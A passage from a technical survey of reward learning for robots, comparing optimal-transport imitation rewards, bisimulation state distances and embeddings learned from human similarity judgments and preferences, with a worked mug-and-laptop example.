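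r(t) = −Σⱼ μₜⱼ · c(xₜ, yⱼ).

If C is the demonstration and c is the distance between cells, A's rewards add up to −0.17 and D's to −0.67. This reward would therefore rank A, which carries the mug over the laptop, above D, which carries it around the laptop but one step late.

The method still did well on standard tests. Luo and colleagues worked offline, so the agent learned from a fixed set of recordings and could not try actions itself. They replaced the true rewards in nine datasets of simulated walking, hopping and running robots with rewards computed using a single demonstration. The resulting policies scored 76.2 on average, where 100 is roughly expert level, compared with 76.9 for the same algorithm trained on the true rewards. Three other imitation methods scored between 55 and 65.

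Dropping the transport plan changed little in this setting. In *Minimal Ingredients for Reward Assignment from Expert Demonstrations*, Dong, Omori and Ross (2025) compared optimal transport with a much cruder reward, the negative distance to the nearest state in the demonstration. On the same kind of recordings and with the same learning algorithm, the crude reward averaged 75.5 and optimal transport 73.5. Two rewards that also took timing into account averaged 77.3 and 78.7. With a stronger, carefully tuned algorithm, all four averaged about 84, within a point of each other, compared with 88.5 for the true rewards. Dropping the plan probably mattered little because few trajectories in recordings of running robots pass through the expert's states in the wrong order.

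Order mattered more when there were several demonstrations. Dong and colleagues used up to 20 and scored each recording against the demonstration it matched best. As demonstrations were added, both rewards that ignore order got worse, while those that use timing performed about as well as before. Luo and colleagues had seen performance improve slightly from 1 to 10 demonstrations, but only on the locomotion tasks.

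An agent that learns online, by trial and error, can find trajectories that no recording contains. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Policy Learning with Temporal Optimal Transport Reward*, give a simple example of how this can go wrong. Suppose the demonstration waits one step at the start and then moves to a second position. An agent that moves there at once and then returns spends the same number of steps at each position, so it earns a perfect reward despite ending in the wrong place. They also note that the transport plan depends on the whole trajectory, so the agent's later actions can change the reward for an early step.

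Their remedy, TemporalOT, changes plain optimal transport in two ways. The ground cost compares three consecutive video frames instead of one, and a frame can match only demonstration frames within 10 steps of the same time. Fu and colleagues tested it on nine simulated robot-arm tasks from the Meta-world benchmark, with two video demonstrations per task and five random seeds. TemporalOT succeeded in 61.1% of trials on average, compared with 35.5% for plain optimal transport with the same discount factor, which sets how much future rewards count. The largest gain was on a task that requires the arm to pick up a stick and push a bottle with it. Success on that task rose from 48.8% to 97.6%. Removing either change made the results worse, so the restriction on timing explains only part of the improvement.

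Dong and colleagues repeated the comparison on these tasks and found a much smaller gap, 50.0% against 43.5%. A simpler rule, which compares each moment with the same moment of the demonstration and smooths the resulting rewards, reached 48.8%. The nearest-state reward, which had done well offline, never succeeded on any task.

Dong and colleagues attribute this failure to the missing temporal structure, but plain optimal transport also ignores order, and it succeeded in 43.5% of trials. A more specific explanation is that the nearest-state reward does not require the agent to cover the whole demonstration. A mug that never leaves the start is always at distance zero from some state of A, so it earns the highest possible reward. Optimal transport puts it at distance 14/6, or 2.33, from A, because the transport plan must match every state of A. In these tasks, covering the whole demonstration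 appears to matter more than following its order.

TemporalOT depends on the agent moving at about the expert's speed. When Fu and colleagues sped up the demonstrations for a basketball task by dropping frames, the success rate fell from 94.4% at normal speed to 91.8% at double speed, 77.2% at triple speed and 43.8% at quadruple speed. *Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video* (Huey, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested a harsher mismatch on ten Meta-world tasks, keeping the first fifth of each demonstration at its original speed and speeding up the rest by a factor of five to ten.

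| Reward | Success, Fu and colleagues | Success, Dong and colleagues | Return with mismatched speed, Huey and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest state | not tested | 0% | not tested |
| DTW | not tested | not tested | 0.01 |
| Optimal transport | 35.5% | 43.5% | 0.04 |
| TemporalOT | 61.1% | 50.0% | 0.11 |
| ORCA | not tested | not tested | 0.50 |

The last column shows returns as a fraction of the expert's. The agent earns reward only on steps when the task is complete, so an agent that finishes late scores low even if it succeeds. This partly explains why the numbers are so small.

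DTW did worst of all, although it should cope well with differences in speed. Huey and colleagues attribute this to its tolerance of waiting. If a mug stops at (1,0) for a hundred steps, almost all of those steps incur no penalty because they match the same state of the demonstration. Only the last step is penalized for the rest of the trip. A learning agent can easily settle into such a stall, even though finishing the trip would bring a lower total penalty. TemporalOT instead pushes the agent to spend equal time on each frame of the demonstration, so the agent moves slowly and often runs out of time.

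ORCA, the method that Huey and colleagues propose, rewards an agent for covering the frames of the demonstration in order, at any speed. The closeness of the agent's state at time t to frame j is P(t, j) = exp(−λ · distance), and the coverage of the first j frames by time t is

cov(t, j) = max{ cov(t−1, j), cov(t, j−1) · P(t, j) }.

Coverage never falls over time, and a frame counts fully only if the agent has covered all the earlier ones. The reward at time t is the coverage of every frame except the last, multiplied by the agent's current closeness to the last frame. The agent therefore earns more by finishing early and staying at the goal.

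With C as the demonstration and λ = 1, the value used in the experiments, C earns 2.14, D earns 1.14 and A earns 0.79. ORCA therefore penalizes both the delay and the laptop, and the laptop more heavily. With λ = 0.5, the order of D and A reverses, with A earning 1.50 and D earning 1.43. λ acts like an inverse bandwidth, and here it determines whether a step of delay lowers the reward more than carrying coffee over a laptop does.

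Partial credit for near misses also caused failures. On the stick-and-bottle task, an agent trained only with ORCA pushed the bottle without picking up the stick, because an arm near the stick already gets some credit for the frames that show it holding the stick. Training first with TemporalOT, which makes the agent spend time on every frame, fixed this. When demonstrations ran at normal speed, this first stage raised ORCA's average return from 0.33 to 0.57.

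No rule for matching moments can correct a poor distance between states. In another task that Fu and colleagues tested, the arm must put a brown block into a hole in a table of nearly the same color. They measured distance between vectors that a pretrained network computed from the images, and those vectors sometimes barely reflected the block. The robot copied the demonstrated movements closely but left the block where it was.

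## Bisimulation: comparing states by their rewards and futures

Time warping and optimal transport start from a distance between single states. Bisimulation derives that distance from the task. Two states are close if they give similar rewards now and lead to similar states later, however different they look. This spares the designer from choosing features or units, but it requires knowing the reward.

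### From exact equivalence to a distance

Bisimulation began in concurrency theory as a way to tell whether two processes behave alike. Givan, Dean and Greig adapted it to reinforcement learning in 2003. Two states are bisimilar if each action earns the same reward in both and is equally likely to lead from either one into any given group of bisimilar states. The definition refers to itself, but a simple procedure can find the groups. It starts with all states in one group, splits any group whose members differ in their rewards or in their chances of reaching some group, and repeats until nothing splits.

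*Scalable methods for computing state similarity in deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (Castro, 2019) describes a grid with an exact copy stacked on top of it. At every move, the agent has a 50% chance of jumping to the other level. The copy doubles the number of states, but each cell is bisimilar to its duplicate, so a planner can treat the two as one.

Exact bisimulation is brittle, as Ferns, Panangaden and Precup explain in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (2004). Suppose two states, neither with any reward of its own, lead to a rewarding state with probabilities 0.50 and 0.51, and otherwise to an unrewarding one. They are not bisimilar, although they are nearly interchangeable. Ferns and colleagues therefore replaced the yes-or-no relation with a distance. In its most common form,

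d(s, t) = max over actions a of { |R(s, a) − R(t, a)| + γ · W(P(s, a), P(t, a)) }.

R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, and P(s, a) is the probability distribution over next states. γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. W is the 1-Wasserstein (optimal transport) distance between the two distributions of next states, with d itself measuring the distance between individual states. The distance between the two states in the example is now 0.01γ times the distance between the rewarding and unrewarding states.

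Since d appears on both sides, the solution is a fixed point. A computer can find it by setting every distance to 0, then repeatedly substituting the current distances into the right-hand side to get new ones. With γ = 0.9, about 44 rounds reduce the error to 1% of the largest possible distance. The fixed point is a pseudometric that is zero exactly when two states are bisimilar. The computation scales poorly, though, since doubling the number of states multiplies the work by roughly 16.

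Taking the maximum over actions also makes this distance pessimistic. On the mug grid, suppose the reward is 1 for every step at the goal and 0 elsewhere, with γ = 0.9. The distance between the laptop's cell (2,0) and the cell beside it, (2,1), is then 8.1, close to the maximum of 10, even though both cells are two steps from the goal and the best policy does equally well from either. The distance is large because the formula compares the cells under the same actions. If the robot moves right twice and then waits, a mug from (2,0) stays at the goal forever, while a mug from (2,1) stays one cell away.

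Castro removed the maximum by considering only what a given policy π would do:

d_π(s, t) = |R_π(s) − R_π(t)| + γ · W(P_π(s), P_π(t)).

R_π(s) is the policy's average reward in s, and P_π(s) is the distribution of its next state. If moves are deterministic, W is the distance between the two next states, which takes much less computation. If the policy carries the mug from either cell to (3,0), as in trips A and C, the rewards are equal and the next state is the same, so the distance between (2,0) and (2,1) falls from 8.1 to 0.

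### Why the distance is attractive

The value of a state, V_π(s), is the total discounted reward that the policy can expect from there on. Castro proved that

|V_π(s) − V_π(t)| ≤ d_π(s, t),

and Ferns and colleagues had proved a similar bound for optimal values and the original distance. The argument follows the recursion. Two values can differ by at most the difference in immediate reward plus γ times the difference in expected next value. If the next values already obey the bound, Kantorovich-Rubinstein duality limits their expected difference to W, and the sum is d_π.

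This is the smoothness condition with K = 1, proved rather than assumed. The immediate average reward obeys it too, because the second term of the distance is never negative. A learner that knew the correct distance could merge all states at distance 0 without losing anything that affects the policy's value. Researchers have used the metric to compress state spaces, to transfer policies between tasks and, in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Bisimulation Metrics* (2024), to treat groups of people fairly.

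*Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning* (Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong, 2021) motivates the approach with a robot that pours coffee. The color of the walls and the clutter on the counter hardly affect what the robot should do, so its representation can leave them out. But a representation that leaves out clutter could also leave out the owner's laptop, which the robot should avoid spilling coffee on.

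### The missing reward

A reward learner cannot compute the bisimulation distance because the formula contains the reward function R, which the learner is still trying to infer from the labels. If the designer substitutes a guess for R, that guess determines which states count as the same.

The reward that counts only steps at the goal puts (2,0) and (2,1) at distance 0, so the distance does not reflect the laptop. If the designer adds a penalty of 1 for being in the laptop's cell, the distance becomes |−1 − 0| + 0.9 × 0 = 1. The penalty also separates earlier states. If the policy leads from (1,0) to (2,0) and from (1,1) to (2,1), then (1,0) and (1,1) are at distance 0.9.

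Bisimulation compares states, so comparing whole trips still requires one of the matching rules from the previous section. If we match trips step by step under the goal-only reward, the distance between A and C is 0, while the distance between A and its delayed copy B is 3.44. The owner has just chosen C over A, which is evidence that the goal-only reward is wrong. But a learner that relies on this distance cannot use that evidence to correct the reward, because it treats A and C as the same behavior.

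Leaving the reward out doesn't solve the problem. *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics* (2021) proves that without a reward function, merging all states into one group is a valid bisimulation, because all rewards are equal and every action leads from the group back into it. The future term in the formula can't separate the states, because it only passes on differences that the reward term creates.

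The on-policy distance also depends on the reward indirectly, through the policy. If the robot trains on the wrong reward, the distance reflects the futures that the wrong reward produces.

### Other sources for the reward term

*Learning Action-based Representations Using Invariance* (Rudolph, Chuck and colleagues, 2024) replaces the reward difference with the difference between two states' vectors. The vectors come from an encoder trained to infer which action an agent took between two successive states. The future term averages over random actions, and the method can learn from random behavior without any rewards. Pretraining with this method sped up later learning in several navigation tasks, including one in photorealistic scans of buildings.

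The method assumes that the differences that matter are those that affect the agent's control. That suits an agent that has to avoid walls. But if the robot carries the mug above the table, moving the laptop doesn't change where the mug can go. Two states that differ only in the laptop's position then have distance 0, although one may be much riskier. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong also mention distances based on how differently a policy acts in two states. These need no reward either, but they are only as good as the policy.

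A second approach starts with the reward model's current predictions and updates the distance as the model improves. For the all-actions version, two results in *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes* (Tao, Xu and You, 2025) together limit how far off the distance can be in the meantime. If the predicted reward is within ε of the true reward for every state and action, no distance is off by more than 2ε/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the largest possible distance is 10 and the bound is 20ε. Guaranteeing with this bound that every distance is within 1 of its true value therefore requires predicted rewards accurate to within 0.05 everywhere, including in states that nobody has judged.

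Updating can also get stuck. If the reward model doesn't yet distinguish the laptop's cell from the one beside it, their distance is 0. If the learner then merges them, the next reward model has to give them the same reward, and the distance stays at 0. The distance can change only if the reward model has access to the unmerged states.

Few papers combine bisimulation with preference learning, and even fewer appear to combine it with inverse reinforcement learning (inferring a reward from demonstrations). *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* (2024) tests a combination with preference learning as a comparison method in an appendix. It adds a bisimulation loss to PEBBLE, the preference-learning algorithm that Metcalf and colleagues also built on. The loss compares vectors from the reward model's second-to-last layer and takes its reward differences from the model's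 own predictions. It pulls together states with equal predicted rewards and similar predicted futures, unless the preference labels push them apart. The paper reports only marginal improvements over plain PEBBLE, but this is weak evidence against the idea because the paper's main method was a different one.

The designer's remaining option is to compute the distance under each reward in a family of candidates and keep the largest. This preserves the bound on values for every reward in the family. With the goal-only reward and the laptop penalty as candidates, (2,0) and (2,1) are at distance 1 and the laptop survives. The guarantee covers only the listed candidates, though, and the learner merges fewer states as the list grows. If every cell could be the goal, the distance would separate every pair of cells, and the learner would over-split again.

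In *Bisimulation Makes Analogies in Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Hansen-Estruch, Zhang and colleagues (2022) also use a family of goals, but they compare pairs of a state and a goal, so that dicing a carrot and dicing a radish can count as the same task. They then train a vector for each state so that the difference between the goal's vector and the current state's vector represents the task. According to the paper, this representation is sufficient for any reward that depends only on the state. That would cover a penalty for the laptop's cell, but not one for moving too fast unless the state includes speed.

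### How well learned versions work

Most research on learned bisimulation distances assumes that the true reward is available. The usual aim is to help an agent ignore distractions, such as a video playing behind a simulated robot. *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction* (2020) introduced DBC, which trains an encoder so that the distance between two states' vectors matches their on-policy bisimulation distance. Several variants followed, with different distance formulas and different additional training tasks.

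Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*, tested five of these methods on simulated robots. The agent received numerical states in 20 tasks and images in 14, with many kinds of added noise, for a total of 370 combinations. They also tested two baselines without a bisimulation loss, SAC, which is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and DeepMDP, which adds reward prediction and self-prediction (predicting the next state's vector) to SAC.

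The study measured how well each encoder filtered out noise, as well as how much reward the agent earned. Let Pos be the average distance between the vectors of two observations that share the same relevant state but have different noise, and Neg the average distance between those of two randomly chosen observations. The denoising factor is

(Neg − Pos) / (Neg + Pos).

It is 1 if noise doesn't affect the vectors and 0 if changing the noise moves a vector as far as switching to a random observation does. If Pos is 1 and Neg is 3, it is 0.5.

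SimSR, one of the bisimulation methods, did best on most tasks with numerical states, and another, RAP, did best on most image tasks. DBC consistently did worst, while the two baselines were competitive. To find out why, Luo, Ni and colleagues chose six noisy tasks with numerical states and added layer normalization, which rescales each vector to a standard range. These are the average scores over the six tasks, out of 1,000:

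| Method | Bisimulation-type loss | Self-prediction | Without layer normalization | With layer normalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | no | no | 435 | 546 |
| DeepMDP | no | yes | 364 | 790 |
| DBC | yes | yes | 226 | 312 |
| DBC-normed | yes | yes | 520 | 570 |
| MICo | yes | no | 411 | 516 |
| RAP | yes | yes | 399 | 491 |
| SimSR | yes | yes | 776 | 772 |

SimSR already has its own form of normalization, so the extra layer made little difference. With that layer, DeepMDP more than doubled its score and matched SimSR without any bisimulation loss. DBC is essentially DeepMDP with a bisimulation loss added, but with the same normalization it scored less than half as much as DeepMDP. SimSR also depended heavily on self-prediction.

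Another test isolated the effect of the distance by training a separate encoder only on the bisimulation loss, using data collected by an ordinary SAC agent. This encoder filtered out some noise, but less than one trained only on self-prediction. Combining the two losses generally didn't improve the denoising factor.

This is fairly good news for a reward learner, because self-prediction, the most useful part of these methods, needs no reward and so avoids the circularity. It resembles the dynamics task that helped Metcalf and colleagues learn from 50 labels, though, like that task, it can collapse by giving every state the same vector. The noise in the 2025 study was also irrelevant by design, since it never affected the reward and the robot could not influence it, but we can't assume the same about the things on an owner's table.

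*Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also objects to the formula itself, because the on-policy version averages rewards before comparing them. In the paper's example, the policy picks one of two actions at random in each of two states, earning 0 or 1. A different action earns the 1 in each state, but the average rewards are equal and the distance is 0. The paper proposes averaging the reward differences over all pairs of actions instead, which gives a reward gap of 1/2. However, the same rule gives each of these states a gap of 1/2 from itself, so the result is no longer a pseudometric.

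They also object to fixing the weights on present rewards and future states throughout training, so they let the balance adapt. Adding both changes to MICo and SimSR improved performance on simulated control tasks, according to the paper, though the main comparison used only three random seeds.

### Sparse rewards and recorded data

Learned bisimulation distances can fail even with the true reward if the agent rarely receives any. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong show that no on-policy distance can exceed the largest difference in reward between two states under the current policy, divided by 1 − γ. Until the agent finds a reward, all the states it visits are therefore at distance 0 from each other. The encoder learns to give them all the same vector, which leaves the policy with no information for finding the reward. Distances can also grow without limit if the encoder relies on a learned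 dynamics model that keeps predicting next states that are farther apart than the current ones.

To test this, the researchers used a task in which the agent balances a pole on a cart, and shrank the range of rewarded angles to 1% of its usual size. DBC struggled, while plain SAC solved the task. With the length of its vectors limited, DBC did as well as SAC. When the researchers added irrelevant random numbers to the state, SAC failed too, but a version of DBC with limited vectors and a bonus for reaching unpredictable states still succeeded. The researchers warn that discarding detail that seems unrelated to the task can lead to unsafe decisions in new situations.

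A preference learner can have a similar problem early on, because a reward model with few labels may predict nearly the same reward everywhere. *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) prevents the collapse by replacing the observed reward with random draws from a learned prediction. The draws always vary a little, so the distances stay above zero. But where all rewards are zero, the guaranteed part of the distance is only noise, since even two independent draws for the same state differ by about 1.13 standard deviations on average. This part therefore does not indicate which states people value differently.

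Another problem is that the on-policy distance depends on what the current policy would earn and where it would go, but recorded data show what other policies did. Luo, Ni and colleagues note that online methods already have this mismatch because they learn from stored experience. An offline agent, however, can't collect the missing transitions. If no recording contains the move from (2,1) to (3,0), the learner has to guess where it leads, and the recursion carries any error back to earlier states. In Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong's worst-case bound on the resulting error in value, the dynamics model's error is multiplied by 180 when γ = 0.9 and the distance uses the same discount. *Stable Offline Value Function Learning with Bisimulation-based Representations* (2024) compares state-action pairs under a fixed policy, so the policy doesn't change while the learner estimates the distance,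 but the method still needs a reward for every recorded step.

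## Learned embeddings and human judgments of similarity

Bisimulation needs the reward that the learner is trying to find. A learned embedding can instead base its distance on other data, usually recordings of behavior with no human input (self-supervised training), preference labels, or people's judgments of which behaviors are alike.

| Source | Tends to merge | Tends to split |
|---|---|---|
| Self-supervised training | Behaviors whose recordings nearly match, whatever they mean to people | Behaviors that look different but serve people equally well |
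| Preference labels | Behaviors that one person values equally, even for unrelated reasons | Behaviors that differ in anything that happened to correlate with the labels |
| Similarity judgments | Behaviors that differ only in details people overlook | Behaviors that differ in a noticeable feature, even if the current task doesn't depend on it |

### Learning from recordings or from preferences

An autoencoder, a common self-supervised method, uses one network to compress a behavior into a short vector and a second to reconstruct the behavior from that vector. Training reduces the squared error of the reconstruction, so the vector keeps the features of the behavior that affect many of the recorded numbers.

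Suppose an autoencoder must encode each of the four mug trips as a single yes-or-no value. If the value records the delay, merging A with C and B with D, the total squared error in the coordinates is 1. If it records the detour around the laptop, merging A with B and C with D, the error is 5, so the autoencoder will record the delay and discard the detour.

*Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić, 2025) describes a real case in which a robot's gestures of fear and excitement have very similar joint positions. An embedding trained on reconstruction therefore places them close together, although people read them very differently.

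Temporal cycle-consistency, another self-supervised method, gives similar vectors to video frames from the same stage of a task. *What Matters to You?* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tested it on a simulated robot that pushes objects to a goal. In one task the user wanted the robot to stay out of a forbidden zone, and in another to push the objects together. The resulting reward was high whenever the robot made progress toward the goal, even if it violated the user's preference.

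Large pretrained models, such as the video model that Luu and colleagues use to spread preference labels, are trained on far more data, but they can also group things by appearance or wording. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) gives the example of a robot that has learned to pack a paintbrush for an art class and now has to choose among new objects. The owner wants it to pack the molding clay, but a vision model may pick a dish scrubber because it looks like a paintbrush, and a language model may pick a toothbrush because the words are alike.

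Preference labels reflect what people value, but a network trained on them can fail to distinguish behaviors that differ in important ways. Suppose a robot's owner dislikes a mug above the laptop exactly as much as a tilted mug. A network that fits this owner's choices can give both the same vector. That does no harm until the owner wants an espresso next to the laptop but still upright. Bobu and colleagues argue that people keep caring about the same features across such changes but weight them differently, so a robot should learn the features separately.

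### Asking which two are alike

Similarity-based Implicit Representation Learning (SIRL) relies on an old idea from psychology. According to *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* (2023), Shepard proposed recovering people's mental representations by collecting similarity judgments and finding vectors that fit those judgments. Judging every pair takes a lot of work, since 1,000 items make 499,500 pairs. Jamieson and Nowak later proposed asking whether one item is more similar to a second or to a third.

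SIRL's similarity query shows a person three trajectories and asks which two are most alike. Bobu and colleagues chose this form because people are better at relative judgments than at deciding whether two things are similar in absolute terms. If the person picks x and y, leaving z as the odd one out, the triplet loss is

max{ d(x, y) − d(x, z) + α, 0 } + max{ d(y, x) − d(y, z) + α, 0 },

where d is the squared distance between the trajectories' vectors and α is a margin. The loss is zero once z is farther from both x and y than they are from each other, by at least α. Training adjusts the embedding network to reduce the total loss over all answers.

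For example, suppose the owner sees A, C and D, and says that C and D are most alike because both avoid the laptop. An embedding that stored the coordinates would put C and D at squared distance 6, C and A at 1, and D and A at 5. With α = 1, its loss would be 6 + 2 = 8. An embedding that stored only whether the mug passes over the laptop, as 0 or 1, would have a loss of 0.

After this training, SIRL freezes the embedding and uses ordinary preference labels to train a small reward network on top of it. Each new person or task needs only a new reward network.

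### Testing SIRL in simulation

Bobu and colleagues first used simulated people in two environments. One of these, GridRobot, is a five-by-five grid with a laptop and two obstacles. A trajectory has nine positions and a final angle, 19 numbers in all. The simulated person cares about four features: the distances to the three objects and the size of the angle.

JacoRobot, a simulated robot arm, has far more numbers per trajectory. Its four features are the hand's height above the table, whether it holds objects upright, its horizontal distance from a laptop, and its distance from a person. For the last feature, a position in front of the person counts as closer than one equally far to the side. The researchers made the trajectories by bending the shortest paths between 10,000 random pairs of start and end points.

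They compared SIRL with four ways to obtain an embedding:

- VAE, a variational autoencoder, learned to reconstruct trajectories without any human input.
- SinglePref learned from the preferences of one idealized person who weighs all features equally.
- MultiPref learned from the preferences of 10 or 50 simulated people, with a shared embedding and a separate reward for each person.
- Random was a network with random initial weights and no pretraining.

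SIRL, SinglePref and MultiPref each received the same number of human answers for pretraining, from 100 to 1,000.

The first measure was feature prediction error. The researchers froze each embedding, fitted a linear formula to predict the four true features from the vector, and computed the mean squared error on new trajectories. The second was test preference accuracy. They drew 20 random reward functions, trained a reward network for each on 10 to 190 preference labels, and counted how many held-out preferences each network predicted correctly.

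With 1,000 similarity queries, SIRL did better than every baseline on both measures in both environments. But with only 100 queries on the robot arm, its preference accuracy was no better than chance. Pretraining SIRL as an autoencoder helped on the grid but hurt on the arm, where the autoencoder alone did very poorly.

The random embedding often beat those pretrained on preferences. On the grid, MultiPref with 50 people predicted the true features worse than Random did. With 1,000 labels split among 50 people, each person supplies only 20. Bobu and colleagues suggest that the preference-trained networks had learned features that merely correlated with their training data, and that a wrongly biased embedding is worse than none.

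In the preference test, though, the researchers let every embedding except SIRL's keep changing during reward learning, because this improved the baselines' results. Random therefore amounted to ordinary reward learning from scratch, and pretraining on other people's preferences often did worse than this.

The simulated people also judged similarity by the four features that determined their rewards. As with Wilson and colleagues' simulated expert, this guarantees that the method's main assumption holds, namely that people notice the features they value.

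### Testing SIRL with people

The user study only partly tested this assumption. Bobu and colleagues recruited 10 people aged 20 to 28, most with a technical background, and simplified the robot-arm environment to two features, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. Each participant answered 100 similarity queries, then gave 100 preference labels for an assigned scenario, such as smoke in the kitchen that requires the robot to stay high above the table. The researchers trained one embedding on everyone's similarity answers and a separate reward network for each person, using 70 labels for training and 30 for testing.

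SIRL's embedding was about twice as good as a random one at predicting the two features. The gain in preference accuracy was statistically significant (p = 0.025) but much smaller than in simulation. The result was almost the same when the researchers left a participant's own similarity answers out of the training data, which suggests that one group's answers can serve other people. However, the shared embedding was trained on 1,000 similarity answers that the random one didn't have, so we can't tell from this study whether each person's 100 similarity answers helped more than 100 extra preference labels would have.

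The researchers had also told participants which two features mattered, and say they "almost 'engineered'" the participants' internal representation. The study therefore shows that people can convey a given pair of features through similarity judgments, but not which features they would have chosen on their own. The researchers' choice of features also shaped the distance.

Some participants struggled to weigh one feature against the other. When several features vary at once, the answer to a similarity query depends on how much each one matters, even though these queries are supposed to be independent of preferences. In the mug example, an owner who picks A and B as the most similar of the three trips is treating the laptop as more important than the delay, while one who picks A and C is treating the delay as more important. An owner with a train to catch might well pick A and C.

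Participants also found that the flat display could mislead them, because two trajectories might look alike from one angle and different from another.

### Similarity from browsing

CLEA, a direct successor to SIRL, does not ask people similarity questions. Dennler and colleagues had 25 people design signals for Kuri, a small home robot, by browsing thousands of videos, sounds and head movements. Participants saw up to 100 options at a time and tried out the ones that interested them. CLEA forms triplets from two behaviors a person tried and one they ignored, or one they tried and two they ignored. It then uses the same triplet loss as SIRL.

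Each participant tried 73 behaviors on average, at about 9 seconds each. The interface also let participants pick a favorite from a set of three, which took 27 seconds. But the browsing data are less precise than direct judgments. A person may try one sound because it is cheerful and another because it is strange, and CLEA will still treat the two as alike. Interest is also closer to preference than similarity is, so a distance learned from browsing is less neutral than the one SIRL aims for.

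Dennler and colleagues tested the embeddings on 42 new people, who ranked sets of five behaviors. A combination of CLEA and an autoencoder best predicted the rankings of videos and sounds. For head movements, a random network tied for first with two versions of CLEA and beat a large pretrained video model.

In a second test, the researchers fitted linear rewards to embeddings of five sizes for each type of signal. Some version of CLEA did best in 13 of the 15 cases, but CLEA without an autoencoder did best in only one. Human judgments and self-supervised training therefore seem to complement each other, at least for video and sound.

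### Using preferences to align images

SIRL's tests used lists of positions and angles as input, but many robots have only camera images. Tian and colleagues' method, RAPL, therefore adjusts a pretrained image network. They define two representations as aligned if, for any three videos, both agree on which of the first two is closer to the third. Nobody can observe the human's representation directly, so RAPL relies on a sample of human answers to such comparisons.

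Instead of asking which videos are alike, RAPL asks for a ranking from best to worst. It takes the best video, i, as the reference point and treats the second-best, j, as more similar to it than the worst, k. The probability of this answer is

exp(−d(i, j)) / [exp(−d(i, j)) + exp(−d(i, k))],

where d is the optimal transport distance between the videos' frames in the embedding. After training, the robot earns reward for matching a good demonstration, as in the optimal transport imitation studies.

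This assumes that better behaviors are more similar to the best one. Two good trips that pass the laptop on opposite sides would move closer together in the embedding, which is useful. But the distance now reflects one person's preference in one task. If the owner switches from coffee to espresso, the robot needs a new set of rankings, a problem SIRL tries to avoid.

In a simulated task, a robot arm had to push two objects to a goal together instead of one at a time. With 150 rankings, RAPL succeeded in about 70% of trials, close to the result with the true reward. Five other image embeddings, used with the same optimal transport reward, succeeded in at most about 10%, so the improvement came from the embedding rather than the matching rule. With 25 rankings, RAPL succeeded in about 45% of trials.

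A reward model trained directly on the same 150 rankings also reached no more than about 10%. It focused on irrelevant parts of the image, while RAPL focused on the objects and the goal. Doubling the rankings to 300 improved the direct model, but RAPL still did much better. However, RAPL's reward also used 10 expert demonstrations, which the direct model did not use.

With an embedding trained on videos of one robot arm, RAPL also taught a different arm the same task about as well as the true reward did. But a program generated all the preferences in these experiments, so we don't know how well the method handles inconsistent human rankings.

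### A shared space for trajectories and sentences

A preference label carries at most one bit of information and doesn't show why the person chose one trajectory over another. *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback* (Hirota, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lets people describe the change they want, such as "move farther from the stove". It extends *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (2024) by adding a method for choosing which trajectory to show next.

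The method first learns a space that contains vectors for both trajectories and sentences. Each training example consists of two trajectories, x and y, and a sentence l that describes how y differs from x, without implying that either is better. If φ is a trajectory's vector and ψ a sentence's vector, the loss is

−log sigmoid( ψ(l) · [φ(y) − φ(x)] ),

where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). It is small when the sentence points in the same direction as the change from x to y. "Move higher" thus becomes a direction in the space. Trajectories that differ in height must lie apart along that direction, but nothing in the loss separates trajectories whose difference no sentence describes.

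In two simulated environments, the sentence vectors pointed in the right direction for 85% and 83% of new examples, compared with about 50% for guessing. Freezing the language model during training reduced these figures to 76% and 73%.

To learn a reward, the system shows a person one trajectory, takes a sentence from them about how to improve it, and adds the sentence's vector to the trajectory's vector. The sum represents an imaginary improved trajectory. The reward model learns to score it above the original and above the improved trajectories that other sentences would have produced. The second comparison assumes that people mention what matters most to them.

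Hirota and colleagues tested this with 10 people and a real robot that had to pick up a spoon while avoiding a pan. Participants gave 20 rounds of language feedback and 20 rounds of ordinary comparisons. Their ratings averaged 23.9% higher for the language method, and each answer took 11.3% less time, including typing. However, eight of the ten found comparisons convenient, while six found language feedback convenient.

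The language is only partly free-form here, because each training sentence described just one of three features that the researchers had chosen: speed, distance from the pan, or success at picking up the spoon. The system is also limited to objects in its training data, and handling vaguer requests such as "Be careful around that stove" remains future work.

### Why one embedding may not serve everyone

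Different people's answers to similarity queries combine well if everyone notices the same features. Suppose one owner says behaviors A and B are the most alike of A, B and C, because only C avoids the laptop. Another owner picks A and C, because only B is late. The first answer requires d(A, B) to be smaller than d(A, C) by at least α, and the second requires the reverse. No embedding can satisfy both, and the combined triplet loss for the two answers is at least 2α.

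If the two groups are the same size, the loss is at its minimum whenever the difference between the two distances is between −α and α, inclusive. If eight people give the first answer and two give the second, the loss is lowest when d(A, C) exceeds d(A, B) by exactly α. This satisfies the majority's full margin but puts the two trips in the wrong order for the minority. The robot can still learn a separate reward for each person, as long as the embedding distinguishes all three trips. But people in the minority will probably have to provide more labels, because the robot generalizes from each label using distances that don't match their judgments of similarity.

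Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, analyze the cost of such a mismatch for a Gaussian process. Take two actions that a person has rated 1, with a similarity of 0.5 to each other and 0.6 to a new action. The predicted rating of the new action is

0.6 × (1 + 1) / (1 + 0.5) = 0.8.

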